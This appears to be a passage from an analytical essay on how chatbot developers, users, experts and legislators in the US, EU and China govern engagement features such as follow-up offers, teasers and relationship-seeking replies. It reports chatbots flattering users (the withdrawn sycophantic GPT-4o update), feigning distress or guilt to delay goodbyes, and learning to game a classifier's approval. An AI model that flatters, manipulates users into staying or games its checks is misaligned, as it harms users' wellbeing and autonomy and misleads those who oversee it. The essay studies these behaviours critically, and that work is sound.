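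Blanket penalties also suit features that almost never help anyone. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's characters sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length. After they penalised long responses and made other changes, the rate of such loops fell by 57.8%. Since these characters' responses averaged about 50 to 65 tokens, a penalty on very long ones would rarely have affected a good response. Thoroughness in an assistant is different because many of its best answers are long.

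A third reason to use a blanket penalty is that training can make a conditional one less effective. The chatbot scores better when the classifier approves its offers, so it will learn to write offers that look useful to the classifier, whether or not they are. The classifier's error rate on the original answers is then a poor guide to its error rate on the new ones. A developer should measure the rate again on the trained chatbot's answers, and switch to a blanket penalty if it rises past the break-even point and retraining the classifier doesn't bring it down.

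Finally, a blanket penalty can be a good temporary measure. When OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o update in April 2025, users lost any improvements along with the flattery, but the flattery was doing harm and separating out the improvements would have taken time. A developer who uses a blanket penalty should record what it is meant to stop and set a date to review it.

If the feature isn't dangerous, the developer can also keep it in a small random share of chats while the penalty applies. Without those chats, the developer couldn't learn what users had lost, because users can't accept offers the chatbot no longer makes.

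## Who should decide which features are acceptable

When a company trains a chatbot to avoid a feature, such as follow-up offers, it decides for every user, including those who liked the feature. Users, developers, outside experts and legislators all have some claim to make such decisions. They differ in what they know about a feature, what they gain from it and how they can enforce a decision, and each group has already made mistakes.

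### Users

A user knows things about their purposes that the company can't see. A nurse might want two-line answers on the ward and a chatty companion during her night-shift break, and nobody else can tell which she wants at a given moment. She also has no commercial interest in the choice.

OpenAI has given users more control over these features since 2025. ChatGPT offers a choice of personalities, some warmer than others, and separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis. Users can address almost anything else, including follow-up suggestions, through custom instructions, which the chatbot reads before each chat. These controls work only as well as the model follows them, and users unhappy with the result can complain or leave.

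Most people probably leave the settings alone. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that OpenAI would keep the product simple for "the 90 percent" and put the full list of models in the settings for a vocal minority. His figure was loose, but there is some evidence about the menu he was discussing, which let people choose between quick models and slower ones that reason first. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. Within days of GPT-5 beginning to make the choice for them, the shares were 7% and 24%. Some of that was probably launch-week curiosity, but many people seem never to have selected an option they could have used.

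The default therefore matters more than the option to change it. Suppose 300,000 of a chatbot's million users would rather not see follow-up offers, and one in ten of those users finds the setting that turns them off. The setting helps 30,000 people, and the other 270,000 keep seeing offers they don't want. The company has in effect decided for those 270,000, although it can say they had a choice.

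A recorded choice can also be a mistake. In 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box that made it discoverable on Google, and some intimate conversations became searchable. Turley conceded to Heath that many people might have ticked the box by accident, and OpenAI withdrew the feature. Someone who asks for a more affectionate chatbot at two in the morning after a break-up may not have thought about it any more carefully. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people who choose whatever appeals to them immediately will also tend to pick the level of relationship-seeking that makes them most attached. A company could apply the change to that night's chat and ask the next day, on a settings page, whether to make it permanent.

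Users also keep a choice only as long as the company offers it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people may still have been choosing it every day. Some of them protested that the newer model was cold. Their preference was clear, longstanding and, for some, probably well considered, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

### Developers

A developer can hide a feature from a random share of chats and see what changes across millions of people, which lets it learn things no single user could. But it also earns more when people return and subscribe, and it judges whether it has met its own standards.

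Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe what happened at OpenAI when a standard conflicted with a usage figure. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

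That month OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, known internally as HH. According to four employees, users in the live test had been more likely to come back to HH daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found that HH did too much to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and some employees noticed the breach of this standard. But it had no test for sycophancy, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the measured rate at which users returned.

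It's harder to say how far commercial pressure was to blame. A company that cared only about return visits would have kept HH, and OpenAI withdrew it almost at once, though after loud public complaints. But the March version it went back to was also too sycophantic, by Altman's own account, and OpenAI kept that one to preserve gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI seems more likely to have given avoiding sycophancy a low priority among several goals than to have planned to hook users.

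In October 2025, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. In its own sample of conversations, taken after GPT-5's release, OpenAI had found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

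Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't show that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach the 5% target. The target counts people rather than minutes, and a company can meet it by making a chatbot more useful. Still, a manager who has to raise daily use by December has a reason to prefer whichever version scores highest on bringing people back, the same measurement that favoured HH.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, responded to the newspaper by repeating the company's published view that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. Two months before the memo, Turley had told Heath that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise time spent, because people who liked the free product would subscribe and there was "no other angle". OpenAI has since introduced advertisements, which weakens that argument. Turley also said that short-term decisions driven by metrics tend to ruin products, and OpenAI did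 bring GPT-4o back in August 2025, at some cost to itself, while overall usage was growing.

A developer can also rewrite its standards. In 2020, OpenAI staff argued over Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Some thought it was too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to do as they wanted. OpenAI stopped working with Replika and in 2021 banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025 it planned to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT. Either policy may be defensible, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the earlier one. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told a newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

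If a company removes a feature that brings people back and its rivals don't, it may lose users to products that serve them worse. Companies therefore have a reason to want rules that bind everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported a Californian law on chatbots and children in September 2026. Wanting common rules may be part of the reason, but the company also had its reputation to think of, since the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents are suing OpenAI.

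### The public, clinicians and independent testers

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of what it called collective alignment. It had asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible responses to difficult prompts, and compared their rankings with its *Model Spec*. Most agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in some places where they didn't.

Members of the public can say which influences they find unacceptable, and unlike the company, they gain nothing from a longer chat. But those surveyed judged single responses on first reading, so they couldn't know how a habit would affect someone over three months. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which objections to accept. Such a survey is better suited to setting limits than to deciding matters of taste. A 60% preference for a warm tone is no reason to impose it on the other 40%, but a large majority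 against chatbots that claim to miss their users would be a reason to stop those claims.

Clinicians know what harm looks like and how it develops. OpenAI says that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped it write scoring guides for long conversations, and in August 2025 it was assembling an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. But when OpenAI had several clinicians score the same responses in a later evaluation, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians also mostly see people who are ill, and a manner that suits those people can annoy others.

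The main weakness of expert advice is that the company decides when to ask for it. OpenAI announced its plan for erotic conversations and said it would ask its new council of experts how such conversations affect wellbeing.

Outside researchers can test a chatbot without the company's invitation. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These two weaknesses matter most for engagement, since dependence develops over many chats.

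Benchmarks test more models at once, but they detect only the patterns they define. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, sends 660 prompts to chatbots and uses other language models to check the replies for six patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and "user retention". A reply counts as user retention if the chatbot tries to foster a friendship in ways that are untrue to what it is. By that definition, the relationship-seeking reply to the failed driving test is a violation and the warm one isn't. Across the 14 models tested, which newer models have since replaced, 48% of replies contained at least one of the six patterns, and one version of Llama 3 showed user retention 97% of the time on the prompts written to elicit it. None of the categories covers follow-up offers or teasers, so a good score is little evidence of how a chatbot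 uses either.

HumaneBench, which a group named Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, is more relevant because one of its principles is respect for the user's attention. A chatbot loses marks if it encourages more conversation when someone has been chatting for hours or is avoiding other tasks. An offer to work out the ceiling paint would lose marks only in those situations, which seems right. At launch, nearly all of the 15 models tested failed on attention, and about two thirds became actively harmful when instructed to disregard the user's wellbeing. Companies that build apps on someone else's model write their own instructions for it, so a model's published standard may not describe the app that people use.

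Outside testers can enforce their findings only through publicity. They can't see a company's logs or its randomised comparisons, and a developer can train a model to do well on a public benchmark without changing much else.

### California's first law and what it left out

Legislators can bind every company at once, and courts can enforce the laws they pass. But legislators know less than a developer about any particular feature, and they have to describe it in words that will still fit several years later. They also gain most from protecting children, which is popular with both parties, so most of the new laws concern minors.

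California passed the first of these laws, SB 243, in October 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This rule would have penalized all offers to draft a letter and all clarifying questions, because both encourage a response.

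The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), contains no rule about engagement. Operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, keep a protocol for conversations about suicide, and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation. According to Built In, some safety advocates, including a national organisation of paediatricians, withdrew their support after negotiations narrowed the bill. Trade groups had opposed the earlier version. California dropped an engagement rule that covered too much without trying one that distinguished between kinds of engagement.

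### Washington's list of techniques

Washington State did try. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", meaning those that cause a companion chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". The rule applies only if the operator knows that the user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors. The bill lists eight examples:

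- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- mimicking a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
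- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently
- soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep up the relationship

The governor signed the law on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Violations count as unfair or deceptive acts under the state's consumer protection law, and the law firm Hunton says the new law lets individuals sue. Oregon has passed a similar restriction, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

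The table applies the Californian and Washington texts, and a European proposal discussed below, to the earlier replies on the paint question and the driving test. It assumes that each law covers the chatbot and the user.

| Text | Offer to work out the ceiling | Teaser about running out of paint | Warm reply | Relationship-seeking reply | Delayed goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, earlier version | Covered | Covered | Possibly covered | Covered | Covered |
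| SB 243, as enacted | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Washington | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| EU KIDS Act, proposed | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Covered if likely to create dependency | Covered if likely to create dependency |

Washington's wording doesn't restrict useful offers or warm replies, because neither prolongs an emotional relationship. For the same reason it probably doesn't cover teasers, so a chatbot could end every answer to a 13-year-old by hinting at something it hasn't said. This gap matters because the list is strongest against guilt and neediness, which people already resented in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, and weaker against curiosity, which kept people chatting with less of a backlash.

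The list can also cover ordinary kindness. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that their grandmother's funeral is tomorrow, and the chatbot ends its reply with "Tell me how it went, if you'd like to." On a literal reading, that sentence prompts the user to return for emotional support. A cautious operator would cut it, although many people would say the same to a grieving teenager. The same problem arises when a chatbot that treats depression suggests repeating an exercise tomorrow, and the engrossed bill has no exemption for such a chatbot.

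Three of the examples contain the word "designed", so a company whose chatbot learned to flatter from thumbs-up data can say it didn't design the chatbot to do that. A court might answer that the company adopted the behavior if it noticed it and kept it. The example about leaving doesn't contain the word, so it will be easier to enforce.

It is unclear whether a general assistant counts as a companion. The engrossed bill covers systems that respond in a human-like way and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes productivity tools only if they do not sustain relationships and produce outputs likely to elicit emotion. An assistant with memory and a friendly manner could easily count as a companion. But Hunton lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions, so companies may have to wait for a court to decide.

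Critics of the bill wanted opposite changes. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called the definitions vague and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked legislators to protect adults as well, and to add first-person words such as "I" and "me" to the list. A ban on first-person words would be easy to check, but it would measure the wrong thing, as a word count does for thoroughness. It would cover "I can also work out the paint for the ceiling" and "I'm sorry, a third time is hard", while a chatbot could still make users feel guilty in the third person.

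### California's second law

In September 2026, California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law, which mostly regulates chatbots' settings rather than what they say. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, push notifications are off by default for children, as is persistent memory, with some allowance for those aged 16 and over. Children can use the chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. Operators must also assess risks before a release, and Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that they must undergo independent child-safety audits.

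An auditor can verify all of these settings without deciding whether a sentence was manipulative, which partly answers the Reason Foundation's objection. However, if the same chatbot provides both, a time limit applies equally to an hour of chemistry revision and an hour with a simulated boyfriend. Parents can lift the limit, but if they change defaults as rarely as other users do, it will stay in place for most children.

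Adam's Law also closes a loophole. Rules that depend on knowing a user's age reward companies for not finding out, so operators must now either determine ages or treat everyone as a child. If they treat everyone as a child, they can relax the settings only for users they know are adults. An adult who doesn't want to prove their age may therefore get the two hours set for children.

### Europe and China

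On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which is not yet law. Article 14 would bar companion and general chatbots accessible to minors from simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would require their use of earlier conversations to be off by default. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

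The European text explicitly covers general chatbots, so it avoids Washington's uncertainty about scope. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, points out that the text would still allow an emotional tone and perceived closeness unless they were likely to create dependency, and adds that the evidence on that link is thin. In one experiment with 284 pairs of adolescents and parents, the adolescents felt closer to a chatbot with a relational style and trusted it more. Those who preferred it also reported more stress and poorer family relationships. But the experiment compared matched written replies, so it can't show whether dependence follows or whether troubled teenagers just like that style more.

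Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that appears only over time. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them back, and no single message would look harmful. He also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training. A company could keep training with a "user continued" label if it tested the resulting chatbot before release. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks and about 2,000 adults to detect a modest separation between wanting and liking, so a short test before release would probably miss such an effect.

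Turning memory off also has drawbacks. Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening, and by morning the chatbot has no record of this. The proposal makes an exception for safety. It's less clear what would happen with a maths tutor, which without memory would have to find out again each day that a pupil can't yet divide fractions.

For adults, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and ban manipulative interfaces. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law already protects such decisions against misleading practices, so a hint that misled someone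 into staying in a chat might be unlawful even if they bought nothing. A useful offer would be safe because it misleads nobody. However, Sibony and colleagues list AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal's protection needs more study.

The proposal relies on users to deal with addictive design by letting them switch off features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament objected, as The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports. Kathleen Van Brempt said that hiding an off switch in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user, and her group wants such features to stay off until users consent. The evidence on defaults supports her position. But asking for consent works only if the company can identify which features are addictive. If every kind of follow-up suggestion counted, most people would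 never see the useful ones, because they tend to keep the default settings, which is also why most now never turn off the bad ones.

China's rules on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 applied to adults as well as minors. It banned providers from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required companion services to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The ban on such goals has the same weakness as Washington's word "designed", since few companies write down that they want users to become dependent. The exit rule covers chatbots that delay a user's goodbye, whatever the company intended, and would not restrict a friendly tone or an ordinary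 follow-up offer.

### Dividing the decision

Technology trade groups such as TechNet would leave most of the choice with users and parents, and want legislators to enforce existing laws and strengthen parental controls before passing new laws. OpenAI relies mainly on published standards, which can be far more detailed than a statute and can change when a model does. Supporters of the new laws reply that companies have broken their own standards when usage was at stake, and that children can't be expected to protect themselves.

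Each position is strongest for a different kind of feature, so combining them is easier than it seems. Users should decide on tone, the amount of explanation and whether they want follow-up offers, because these are mostly matters of taste and users can change their minds. The developer's standard should cover warnings, because users can't tell when an answer is missing one they need. It should also cover teasers, which are hard to define in a statute but fairly easy to find in transcripts.

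A company with a usage target needs an outside check to keep to its standard. A law could require the company to tell an auditor which engagement labels it trains on, how often its chatbot repeats an offer after a refusal, and whether the staff responsible for the chatbot's behaviour objected to a release. Legislators would not have to define a good offer. If OpenAI had had to report in April 2025 that it was overruling its Model Behavior team, it might still have released HH, but it would have had to put its reasons in writing.

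Outright bans should cover conduct that hardly anyone would endorse on reflection. Washington's eight techniques aren't equally suited to a ban, so each should be considered separately before anyone adopts the Nexus of Privacy's proposal to extend them to adults. Banning feigned distress when someone tries to leave would take almost nothing from adults, except those who have asked for it in a story, but banning romantic companions would take away something that some adults have chosen and would choose again. A better rule for those adults is to keep the feature off until they ask for it and require the company to ask them again after a month. The company should also have run a long trial and tell them the results.

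Minors need stricter defaults, and the limits should loosen with age instead of ending abruptly at 18. Zarkos similarly warns against assuming that maximum parental control is always best. A 12-year-old's assistant might have no memory outside schoolwork and no relationship-seeking. At 16, the user could turn memory on, and a parent could still see that it was on. The assistant should be equally kind at both ages and suggest the next maths problem to the 12-year-old as readily as it suggests ceiling paint to an adult.
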